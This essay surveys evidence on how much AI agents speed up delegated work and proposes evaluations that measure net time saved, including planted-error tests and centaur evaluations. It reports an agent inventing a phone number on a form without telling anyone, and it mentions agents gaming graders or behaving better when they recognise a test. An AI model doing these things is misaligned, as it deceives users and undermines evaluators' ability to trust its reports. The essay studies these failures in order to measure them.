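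The records contain a little evidence about supervision. On one day in June, the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours. The heaviest 1% averaged about 71 hours a day, which is possible only with several agents running at once. Outside OpenAI, about two thirds of users never ran two at the same time during the week studied. The first request in a session was more than twice as likely as the fourth to be a job of over an hour. Johnston and colleagues infer that users hand over the main job first and refine it afterwards. Some of those later requests may be repairs, which would look much the same as refinements in these figures.

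### The same request to two products

Perplexity, an AI search company, sells both a search assistant and an agent called Computer. In *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where the same person had typed nearly the same request into both. In 10,000 matched pairs, the agent worked alone for an average of 26 minutes per session, and the search assistant for 33 seconds. They estimate that the agent cut the time to complete a task from 269 minutes to 36.

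Those last two figures are based on estimates, not timed work. In an article about the study, also titled *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang explains that the researchers listed the actions the agent took, set aside the ones the search assistant could also do, and estimated how long an experienced person would need for the rest. This method makes an inefficient agent look better, because if the agent takes twice as many steps as the job needs, the estimate of how long a person would need also roughly doubles.

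The 36 minutes appear to be 26 minutes of machine work plus ten minutes that the researchers assumed a person would spend supervising. People who delegate long jobs complain about supervision, but it would have to take about four hours to eliminate the time saving. A second estimate, in which a language model judged the times from the requests, gave similar results. In 25 interviews, users claimed much larger speedups, from 5 to 300 times.

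The researchers inferred quality from the mood of the user's next message, and found dissatisfaction 55% less often with the agent. This method misses users who leave with a faulty spreadsheet and never write back. People who send the same request to two products may also be unusual. Some were probably trying out the new one, and others may have turned to it because the first answer was poor.

Users stopped the agent in 3.7% of sessions and the search assistant in 3.4%. Yang suggests that people largely trust the agent to finish. They may also have been doing something else, because people are far less likely to watch for 26 minutes than for 33 seconds. But the agent did pause for approval, an answer or some other input in 38% of sessions.

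All these data belong to Perplexity and come from the agent's first three months, when its users were mostly enthusiasts. Yang warns that the sizes of the gains are approximate.

### METR's 5,305 transcripts

A transcript of a whole session shows more than the opening request, including how the user reacted. METR used 5,305 transcripts from January 2026, in which seven of its technical staff worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The aim was to see whether such records could replace expensive experiments. For each person and each day, the analysis calculated

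time savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI

METR used the timestamps to measure time spent with AI, counting the ten-minute windows in which the person had typed something. Each window counted once, even if several sessions were open. To estimate the time without AI, METR used GPT-4o to shorten the transcripts and GPT-5 to estimate how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the successful parts. Rejected and abandoned work counted as zero.

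The factors ranged from about 1.5 to about 13. The person with the highest factor had at least 2.3 main agents running on average, while the others had between 1.05 and 1.5.

METR treats these factors as a "soft upper bound" on how much more productive the staff became, and nearly all its reasons suggest the factors are too high. People use Claude Code where they expect it to help, so the transcripts omit the work it's bad at. Staff mostly work in their own specialties, where they would be faster than a typical engineer. The model's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of the 34 human estimates METR compared them with, and mostly too high. Staff who guessed their own daily speed-up also gave lower figures than the analysis.

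Errors that users don't notice also raise the factor, because METR told GPT-5 to count a job as successful if the user moved on without complaint. The choral society's office manager checked twenty rows of her list, saw nothing wrong and went on to the newsletter, so her session would count as a success. The method can also miss time spent checking. Someone who types at 10:02, reads the agent's code until 10:35 and then types again has worked for 33 minutes, but METR would count 20.

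### Work that nobody would have done by hand

One reason for caution is task substitution, in which people take on work only because they have an agent. The factor counts all the hours that this work would have taken by hand as time saved, even though people would never have spent those hours. METR calls the time-consuming but low-value examples "Cadillac tasks".

This correction is sizable. In an internal survey, Anthropic's staff said that 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have happened without it. METR checked eight code changes by one of its own staff and found that about three and a half wouldn't have been made without AI. Those changes accounted for roughly 47% of the time all eight would have taken by hand.

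METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours a day coding with a factor of 4 and another four hours in meetings. That person does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, a factor of 2.5 for the whole day. If 47% of the coding was work they would have skipped, and that work had no value, the factor falls to about 1.6. The extra work is usually worth something, so the true factor for such a person would lie between 1.6 and 2.5. The 47% comes from one person and eight changes, so it only illustrates how much substitution can matter.

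Similarly, in a sample of requests to Perplexity's agent, 23% included a kind of work that the same person had never attempted with the search assistant. Yang thinks this wider scope is possibly more important than the time saved, and that may be right. A small charity that could never afford a programmer gains a lot from its first script, but it hasn't saved a programmer's fee, because it would never have hired one.

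### More than a day's work in a day

Epoch AI applied a version of METR's method to 41 core contributors to Codex's public code. Three language models read each merged change and estimated how long an engineer would need to write it without AI. Epoch AI took the median estimate for each change and added up each person's estimates by day.

By this estimate, 8.2% of working days in the second quarter of 2026 contained more than 24 hours of work. Epoch AI compares this with 2% a year earlier, but that figure comes from about two days out of 101. The shares for the third and fourth quarters of 2025, based on 1,000 days in total, were 0.7% and 1.0%, so the rise since late 2025 is probably larger than the increase from 2% to 8.2%.

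The estimates are rough. For a typical change, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. Even if all of them were double the true figure, the days in question would still contain work that would take at least 12 hours by hand. Part of the effect may come from how Epoch AI assigns work to days. If an engineer works for a week and saves everything on Friday, the whole week's work is counted on Friday. That was also possible in 2025, so it doesn't easily explain the increase.

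Epoch AI also treats its figures as an upper bound, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different. Unlike METR, it doesn't estimate how long anyone worked, so its results can't be turned into a speed-up. But it counts only merged code, which is a stricter test than whether the user changes the subject.

| Records | Who holds them | How researchers estimated the size of the work | What counted as success |
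|---|---|---|---|
| Codex requests | OpenAI | A model read the requests | Nothing |
| Perplexity sessions | Perplexity | Estimated human time for each of the agent's actions | No displeasure in the user's next message |
| Claude Code transcripts | METR | A model read shortened transcripts | The user approved or moved on |
| Changes to Codex's code | Anyone, on GitHub | Three models read the changes | The project merged the change |

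### How much faster Anthropic's research goes

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. By the third quarter, code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to an Infobae report on Anthropic's October securities filing. That increase probably overstates the productivity gain too.

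METR tried to measure how fast Anthropic's models improve, which is closer to the final result. Its staff spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Their main measure was an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. They concluded that since October 2025 the models had been improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this, and that METR tentatively estimates that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

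The figure of two is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

Readers also can't see a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help competitors. METR was free to say when its findings depended on redacted material and to share its main conclusions about risk. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not settle the matter.

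Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that METR doesn't accept payment for such work, though AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could be read as one sudden jump with no lasting change of pace, and that only the internal models rule this out. An outsider therefore has decent reason to believe that Anthropic's progress has sped up, but has to trust METR for most of the reasons to think AI is the cause.

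A doubling of progress would imply a much larger effect on individual researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.)

1. Models improve through more computing power and through better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra widens this to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty.
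2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the first increases, the work has to increase by the square of the speed-up, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the figure today has to be higher still, perhaps 10.

Staff at Anthropic informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to the calculated figure, but such reports are weak evidence, because people in METR's first randomised trial misjudged even whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. The calculation is also very sensitive to its starting point. If progress has sped up by a factor of 1.4, the first two steps give a speed-up of about three times.

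None of this requires reliable agents. A researcher can start ten experiments, discard seven that went wrong and still be far ahead, if the failures are easy to recognise. METR's result also concerns well-specified tasks, on which models already do best. It is good evidence that skilled people can get a lot out of agents, but weak evidence about whether an agent will do a particular afternoon's work correctly.

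### Two very long proofs

Agents have completed far longer work in mathematics than anything in these records, without the usual worry about hidden mistakes. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher's direction.

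A month later, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), Axiom Math's account, says that dozens of agents directed by the company's staff completed the work in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

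In both projects the mathematicians already had a human proof. The task was to rewrite it in a formal language precise enough for a program called a proof checker to verify every step. The checker accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and what has already been proved, no matter how confident an agent is or how convincing its explanation sounds.

A checker that tests each step keeps errors from accumulating over a long task. If a proof has 1,000 steps and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, its chance of producing a flawless proof without a checker is effectively zero. With a checker, the agent immediately learns which steps failed and retries them, so it needs about 1,111 attempts at individual steps on average. Real proofs are harder, because some steps may be beyond the agent and a bad plan can lead to a dead end, but in both cases the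 agent gets visibly stuck instead of handing over a false proof.

A checker can't confirm that the agents have proved the right theorem. If a term is defined slightly wrongly, they may produce a valid proof of a different theorem. A person who knows the subject therefore has to read the final statement and every definition it depends on. For Fermat's Last Theorem, that means reading a few lines. The classification of finite simple groups takes much more care, because its statement covers 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptions, all of which must be defined correctly. That is still far less work than reading the 15,000-page proof, and mistakes in definitions used only within the proof can't make the final result false.

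Experts also have to supply a plan and notice when it isn't working. Neither project shows how agents would have managed without this help, or how much the experts' time was worth. Both projects were successes that companies chose to announce, and a similar project that failed after three weeks might never have become public.

The office manager has no equivalent of a proof checker. A program could confirm that no row of the old list disappeared without a reason, which would have caught the missing member, but it couldn't confirm that "phone only" means no newsletter, because nobody has written that rule down.

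### Better agents or better users

People are handing over more and longer work to agents. This may be because agents have become more reliable, and METR's growing time horizons show that they can finish longer tasks than before. People may also have learned which jobs to delegate and how to monitor them.

Much in the Codex records supports the second explanation. Usage differs enormously between OpenAI and everyone else. Johnston and colleagues point out that if only the model mattered, usage would look similar wherever the same model was available. OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff, among others, went from doing about 20% of their AI work in Codex to about 75% within a month, while the company was running training sessions. Engineers had switched months earlier, with weaker models.

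Users were also building up reusable ways of working. Codex lets people save instructions for a recurring job as a "skill", and the share of active users who used at least one rose from 5.4% to 26.6% between March and June. Johnston and colleagues also cite *Agentic Coding and Persistent Returns to Expertise*, a 2026 report in which Hitzig and others at Anthropic argue that agents make supervision and checking central to getting value from AI, and make knowledge of the subject more valuable.

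There are more ordinary explanations too. OpenAI opened Codex to its free and cheapest plans and released desktop apps during this period. The study also includes anyone who made at least one day-long request in a month, so its count doesn't separate satisfied regular users from people who tried it once and gave up.

Learning and better access probably explain most of the difference between groups, because the groups had similar models at the same time. Better models probably explain more of the growth in the size of jobs, because the agents of 2024 could not have done a week's work even for a practiced user. To separate these effects, a company could follow the same users through a change of model, and compare new users with experienced ones on the same model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity have the records to do this, but they would still need a better measure of success than the absence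 of customer complaints.

People mostly give an agent jobs they expect it to do well, so even a high success rate in the records would be weak evidence about the work they keep for themselves. METR makes this point about its own transcripts. If the office manager stops trusting the agent with the member list but uses it every week to lay out the newsletter, the company's records will look like those of a satisfied regular customer.

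## Which evaluations would predict reliability over hours of joint work

A company could use the net time saved by delegating as a better measure of success than the absence of complaints. This is the time a job would take by hand, minus all the time people spend on it when an agent does it, including the time they later lose to the agent's mistakes. An evaluation helps people decide what to delegate if its scores predict the net time saved.

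### The net benefit of delegating

In an invented example, a job takes 120 minutes by hand. Delegating it takes 10 minutes of instruction and 25 minutes of checking. One result in five has a visible fault that takes 80 minutes to repair. One in ten contains an error that nobody notices until later, when it costs 600 minutes. The expected cost of delegating is

10 + 25 + (0.2 × 80) + (0.1 × 600) = 111 minutes

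so delegation saves only 9 minutes on average. If the user caught and repaired every error at once, the cost would be

10 + 25 + (0.3 × 80) = 59 minutes

and delegation would save 61 minutes, even though the agent makes just as many mistakes.

A benchmark would score this agent at 70% whether its errors are visible or go unnoticed, but the expected time would range from 59 minutes if every error is visible to 215 minutes if every error goes unnoticed. A 90% agent whose errors all go unnoticed would take 95 minutes, so it would be worse to work with than a 70% agent whose errors are all visible.

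The result also depends heavily on when researchers measure it. Until someone finds the silent errors, the average job appears to take 51 minutes of the user's time, so a user who answered a survey in the first week would report saving 69 minutes per job rather than the actual 9. Any evaluation that ends when the agent hands back its work has the same problem.

In this example, delegation stops saving time once more than 11.5% of results contain a silent error. Halving the rate of visible faults would save 8 minutes per job, while halving the rate of silent errors would save 30.

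The calculation counts everything in minutes, which works better for work on a member list than for work that could send a payment to the wrong person. It also assumes that someone would otherwise do the job by hand. If nobody would, the value of the result should replace the 120 minutes.

### How to test whether scores predict anything

Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts a separate outcome that people care about. A university can check the predictive validity of its entrance exam by comparing applicants' scores with their later grades. Researchers could check an evaluation of agents in a similar way:

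1. Score several models and publish the results.
2. Give the same models to people for their ordinary work, choose at random who gets which model, and measure the net benefit over the following weeks or months.
3. Check whether the higher-scoring models brought more benefit, and whether the scores predicted this better than something simpler, such as the models' release dates.

Unless models are assigned at random, people may give them different jobs. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) compared pull requests made with Claude Fable 5 and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Developers merged those made with the weaker model 2.6 percentage points more often. When Hua compared only pull requests by the same developer in the same project, the difference shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant.

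Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so even an irrelevant test may seem to predict useful work. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed the scores of 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks. A single general factor explained about three quarters of the variation shared by the benchmarks, and release date alone explained half of the variation in that factor. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) controlled for models' size, family and scores on other tests, and found that commonsense benchmarks predicted performance on related language tasks unevenly.

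### Few studies and few models

Studies that compare test scores with what people achieve using a model cover very few models. The medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, which found that exam scores were largely unrelated to people's results, included three models. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) included two, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

Chang and colleagues tested each model alone on 396 questions from the MMLU benchmark, then asked people to answer the questions by chatting with it. Alone, GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than Llama. When people used the models, the gap was 9 points, or 5 if they had first tried to answer by themselves. People sometimes left out information the model needed, but they also caught some of its mistakes, and Llama made more mistakes. Across questions, the correlation between a model's accuracy alone and the accuracy of people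 using it was only about 0.45. It would have been around 0.9 if the two had differed only by chance.

Comparing two models can't show whether a benchmark ranks models correctly, because a useless benchmark would put them in the right order half the time. Even with ten models, if the observed correlation between scores and outcomes were 0.6, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.9.

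Hua's main study is the most relevant to delegated work. In June 2026, a US export-control directive cut off access to Fable 5 three days after its release, and Anthropic restored access 19 days later. Most Fable 5 users switched to Opus 4.8, which had scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Hua compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5, to control for changes that affected everyone, such as holidays.

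Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to 4.3. Hua also studied five upgrades in which developers chose to switch to a model that scored 5 to 18 points higher. These developers' merge rate changed by −0.9 points, with an interval from −1.9 to 0.2.

These results give a buyer good reason not to expect an 11-point lead on a benchmark to show up in merge rates. They are weaker evidence about the amount of useful work, for several reasons:

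- Developers who switched had already merged 94.5% of their pull requests in the week before the upgrade, which left little room for improvement.
- In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the authors themselves had merged 95%. A merge therefore shows only that the developer was satisfied at the time.
- The number of pull requests merged per week rose by 2.4% compared with developers who didn't switch, but the interval runs from −4.9% to 10.2%. A gain of 10% would be worth having.
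- Merge rates don't include the time developers spent on instructions, checking and repairs.
- SWE-Bench Pro has many faulty tasks, so the 10.8-point lead may be a poor measure of the difference between the models.

Hua suggests that developers mostly delegate jobs the older model could already do. If so, they need to know how often a model fails at jobs well within its ability, which a benchmark of very hard tasks doesn't measure.

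Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, tested more models in two experiments, both published under the main title *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. Merali (2024) gave 300 professional translators one of 13 models or no AI. A tenfold increase in a model's training compute led to 12.3% faster work and better grades. In Merali (2025), more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers used one of 13 models. Each year of model progress cut the time a task took by 8%, with smaller gains on work that required agents to use tools. Better models therefore do help users, but the experiments measured progress by training compute and calendar time, not by benchmark scores.

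Zhu also describes a study of ten models that tested whether new occupation-based benchmarks predict scores on GDPval, which is itself a benchmark. Zhu's own analysis also predicts benchmark scores from other benchmark scores. Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks, of which 53.4% came with some evidence that they measured what they were supposed to, and 16% reported uncertainty or a statistical test when comparing models.

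### Why rare failures take 300 runs to rule out

Researchers need about 300 independent runs without a failure to be 95% confident that an agent fails at less than 1% of jobs of a certain kind. If the agent failed at 1% of them, its chance of completing n runs without a failure would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 10% takes only 29 runs without a failure.

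An agent is likely to pass such a test only if its true failure rate is well below the limit. With a true rate of 0.5%, it would complete 300 runs without a failure only 22% of the time, and with a rate of 0.1%, 74% of the time. The runs must also cover the range of jobs people will delegate, because 300 successes with one member list are little evidence that the agent can handle invoices.

Running a benchmark 300 times is affordable when the tasks are short and a program can mark them. *日常生活成AI最大考驗？* (張, 2026) reports that a run of ShellBench cost $1.01 with GPT-6 Astra and $0.17 with GPT-6.1 Sol, so 300 runs would cost about $300 and $50 respectively. But 300 four-hour sessions with a human partner would take 1,200 hours and cost $60,000 for each model at $50 an hour, the rate METR paid in its second developer trial.

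With fewer sessions, researchers may not even be able to tell whether delegation saves time. If they ran 40 sessions of the job in the invented example and found silent errors in four, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 24%. Delegation would save 52 minutes per job at the low end of that range and lose 73 at the high end.

### What different evaluations can measure

Several kinds of evaluation could provide parts of the net-benefit calculation:

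| Evaluation | What it captures | Main cost | How people or models could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | How often an agent fails at the same job | Computing, which is cheap for short tasks | Developers train on similar tasks |
| Long relays, where each step starts from the last result | Damage that builds up | Computing, and a reliable grader for each kind of file | An agent restores an old copy instead of doing the work |
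| Fixed tasks with a human partner | Time spent instructing and checking, and misunderstandings | Participants' hours | Developers tune models for known tasks, or organisers pick unusually skilled partners |
| Expert review of finished work | Faults that programs miss, and the time needed to repair them | Experts' hours | Polished presentation distracts reviewers from wrong content |
| Planted errors | Whether the agent reports problems and the user notices them | Writing new, believable problems each time | An agent raises alarms about everything, or behaves better because it recognises a test |
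| User panels with diaries | Real jobs, supervision and late discoveries | Months of participants' time | Companies recruit enthusiasts, and unhappy users drop out |

Repeated short runs are the cheapest evaluation, but they can rank models wrongly for long work. In DELEGATE-52, GPT 5 fell from third of six models after two interactions to last after 20. ORGWorld, a new benchmark, simulates nine-hour workdays in which responsibilities change and agents must follow an organisation's rules. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the other 16 models stayed below 20%. The test clearly separates the models, but no published evidence yet shows that its ranking matches what users experience.

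Tests are easier to game once their tasks are public. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail, including checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner set of tasks. That would help with faulty and memorised tasks, but not with a sound benchmark that measures something users don't need.

The most direct way to study silent errors is to plant errors and see whether the agent reports them. For the member list, researchers could include an old backup with a recent date and check whether the agent mentions it. They would also need to include harmless files that look odd, because an agent that flagged every file would catch every real problem but be exhausting to work with.

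Diaries are the only method in the table that follows real jobs until late errors appear. Researchers should ask for an entry soon after each job, while memories are fresh, and have experts check a random sample of the work for errors that users missed.

### Centaur evaluations

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, argue that researchers should more often test people and AI systems together, in what they call centaur evaluations. The organisers of such an evaluation decide who takes part, what the person and the model can each see and do, and how to score the result.

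Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* describes a team's performance with model i as

Y = fᵢ(K, L)

where K is the budget of computing or tokens and L is minutes of human time. Setting L to zero gives the score of the AI alone, and setting K to zero gives the score of the person alone. Testing several values of L shows how much supervision is worth. Suppose an agent's report scores 60 alone, 85 with half an hour of human help and 87 with an hour. The first half hour improves the report a lot, and the second probably isn't worth anyone's time.

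This is closer to delegated work than a benchmark without people is, but Y usually measures only the quality of the result at the end of the session. To measure net benefit, the organisers would have to follow the work afterwards and account for the harm from errors that went unnoticed.

The most practical objection is that these evaluations need many participants. People differ a lot in skill, which makes small differences between models hard to detect. If completion times typically vary by 30% around the average, researchers need about 140 people per model to have a good chance of detecting a 10% difference. Having each person work with several models reduces this number, but people learn from one session to the next, which can skew the comparison.

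In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) propose screening models with ordinary benchmarks, using simulated people during development, and reserving tests with real participants for models nearing an important release. They acknowledge that current simulations underrepresent tiredness, emotion and the variety of real users.

Training simulated users on real conversations can make them more accurate. When Chang and colleagues did this, the correlation between simulated and real users' accuracy on new questions rose by more than 20 points. But their users were answering multiple-choice questions, which is much easier to simulate than making changing requests over an afternoon.

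Another objection is that these proposals have a second aim, which can conflict with predicting what will save time. Haupt and Brynjolfsson, like Kulveit and colleagues, want evaluations to steer companies towards AI that helps people instead of replacing them, which may be a good goal. *CentaurEval* (2025), for example, uses coding tasks designed so that neither a person nor an AI system can get the best result alone. Such tasks help compare how well models collaborate, but they can't show how often ordinary work needs collaboration. Including the AI's solo score, as the Stanford formula does, avoids penalising an agent that doesn't need help.

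Stanford Digital Economy Lab is still preparing its own centaur evaluations, so nobody can say yet how well they predict later use.

### Open-world evaluations

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) proposes studying a few long, messy tasks in real settings. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and researchers read the records of its work instead of relying on a single score. Several members of the group also worked on the Princeton study of reliability.

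In their first test, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenClaw harness to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The agent needed help five times, but the researchers considered only one of these avoidable, when it couldn't find login details it had already received. The test cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and the agent spent nearly all the rest checking whether Apple had replied.

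A program that checked only whether the app was in the store would have recorded a complete success. But the app's sound switch did nothing, and its store picture had formatting errors. The records also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form without telling anybody. It had asked for help with the login details earlier in the same run, so asking for help once did not guarantee that it would ask again.

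A single success is weak evidence of reliability, because it is statistically consistent with a success rate as low as 2.5%. Kapoor and colleagues accept this, and say that such tests can't cleanly rank models. They want to find out what agents can do under good conditions, because abilities that are rare and expensive now may soon become common. Human help also makes it harder to tell what the agent itself achieved, so they recommend recording every intervention and publishing the full records.

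These tests are therefore a poor way to choose between two models, but they can suggest what larger tests should check. Someone writing a benchmark might not have thought to check whether a model invents a phone number. After seeing this happen once, researchers can include a form with a missing detail in 40 sessions and count how often the model makes one up. Epoch AI's trial on its own staff's work could provide similar cases.

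### A protocol for a four-hour session

One test could combine the strengths of these methods. The design proposed below is untried, and its numbers are starting points.

Before the session, professionals write a private set of jobs from their own field. Each job has a short request, a folder that includes some outdated files, and a page of background that only the human participant sees. The organisers plant six problems in each job, along with some harmless oddities. They recruit people who do this kind of work, give them an hour of practice, and randomly assign each person a model without naming it. Every model runs in the same harness.

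At **0:00**, the participant reads the background and gives the agent the job in their own words. They can then work however they like. Software records the minutes they spend instructing, checking, repairing and waiting.

**2:00.** The participant receives a change to the request. For the member list, lapsed members now belong on a separate sheet.

**3:00.** The agent receives an exception that also applies to work it has finished. People who lapsed this year should go back on the main list, including any whose records the agent has already merged.

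At 4:00, the participant accepts the result, marks it for repair or rejects it, and lists any faults they know of. The agent separately reports what it did and what it is unsure about.

The next day, two experts who don't know which model did the work look for errors in the files and the agent's records. They compare what they find with both lists and count an error as silent if it appears on neither.

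**Four weeks later**, someone else uses the accepted files for a follow-up job, such as sending tax forms to members. The organisers record how much time this person loses to mistakes in the files.

The final score is the total human minutes, including repairs and later losses. To measure the net benefit, the organisers would also need a group that does the jobs without AI. They can leave this group out if they only want to compare models, because the time the jobs take by hand does not depend on the model. METR's eight-hour pilot similarly avoided asking people to work without AI.

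Forty sessions per model would test 240 times whether the agent or the participant notices a planted problem. If 20% went unnoticed by both, the margin of error would be about 5 points, or somewhat more because problems in the same session aren't fully independent. Planted problems are more common than real ones, so the organisers would also need experts to review ordinary jobs to find out how often real problems arise. If one arises in half of those jobs, a 20% miss rate means that 10% of jobs contain a silent error, as in the invented example.

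Testing ten models would take 1,600 hours of participants' time, which costs $80,000 at $50 an hour. If the two experts spent a combined hour on each result, at $100 an hour, reviewing all 400 results would add $40,000. Writing the jobs, running the models and doing the follow-up work would cost extra. The total is a lot for a university group but very little for a company that sells these models.

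There are good reasons to doubt that the test would work. Participants who know that researchers are watching may check more carefully than they would at work. Agents may also recognise a test and report problems more honestly than usual. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent about the evaluation, reasoning that success shows an ability whether or not the agent knows it is being tested, but that reasoning doesn't apply to a test of honest reporting. Models also vary so much between fields that good results with member lists might not carry over to legal filings.

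The organisers would therefore have to check whether the test's scores predict how well models do in real work. They could give the same ten models to several workplaces for three months, switch each person to a randomly chosen model every week, and combine diaries with expert review of a sample of the work. Companies would have released better models by the end, but the study would still be useful for finding out whether the test works. If four-hour scores predicted how well one generation of models did over three months of real use, buyers could give the next generation's scores some weight straight away.

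### How forecasters adjust benchmark trends

People who forecast AI progress want to know how much agents will speed up real work, but they mostly have benchmark trends to extrapolate. One option is to shorten METR's time horizons to account for an 80% success rate and for the speed of a worker who already knows the project. Together, these corrections cut a 12-hour horizon to between 7 and 36 minutes. The range is wide, and both corrections are based on limited data.

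In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that corrections like these can't turn a benchmark into a proper scale of ability. Scores can show that one model is better than another but not by how much. If time horizons measured ability directly, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, from about 5 hours to 12, would be larger than all earlier progress combined. Minutes saved don't measure general ability either, but they avoid part of this problem because saving 60 minutes on a job is twice as good as saving 30.

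Discounting benchmark results heavily can also be wrong. On the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), Ajeya Cotra notes that Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of METR's 19 tasks longer than eight hours, though it solved only four reliably. Cotra also points out that people usually split a month-long project into smaller parts. If agents can do that well, they may manage far longer projects than their time horizons suggest.

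The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to predict when AI companies would rather lose their human programmers than stop using AI for coding. It no longer relies on time horizons alone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it explains that nobody knows which horizon would correspond to that point, or whether any horizon would be enough. It now gives most weight to coding uplift and also uses AI companies' revenue.

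The simple version of its model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months remaining = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is uplift today, U is the uplift at which the milestone arrives, and D is the number of months u − 1 takes to double. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that u is 2, U is 20 and D is five months, which gives about 21 months. But the evidence about u is poor. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from METR's second developer trial, as roughly the lowest plausible value, which would give 44 months. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an April survey, which would give 13 months.

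The forecasters then use their own judgement to adjust their full model's results. One lowered the chance of reaching the milestone by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, partly because poor judgement or misaligned behaviour in AI models might limit uplift even as their technical skill improves.

A four-hour test with research engineers could replace the guess about u with a measurement. If the test found an uplift of 1.5, with a margin of error from 1.3 to 1.7, the simple model would give 24 to 30 months, assuming D is five months. Researchers would have to repeat the test with new models to measure D as well.

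The results would depend heavily on whether the evaluations ran long enough to catch late errors. In the invented example, delegation at first appears to cut a 120-minute job to 51 minutes, an uplift of about 2.4. Once the silent errors surface, the total rises to 111 minutes and the uplift falls to 1.08. With Kokotajlo's other estimates, the milestone is 19 months away at the first uplift and 39 months away at the second.
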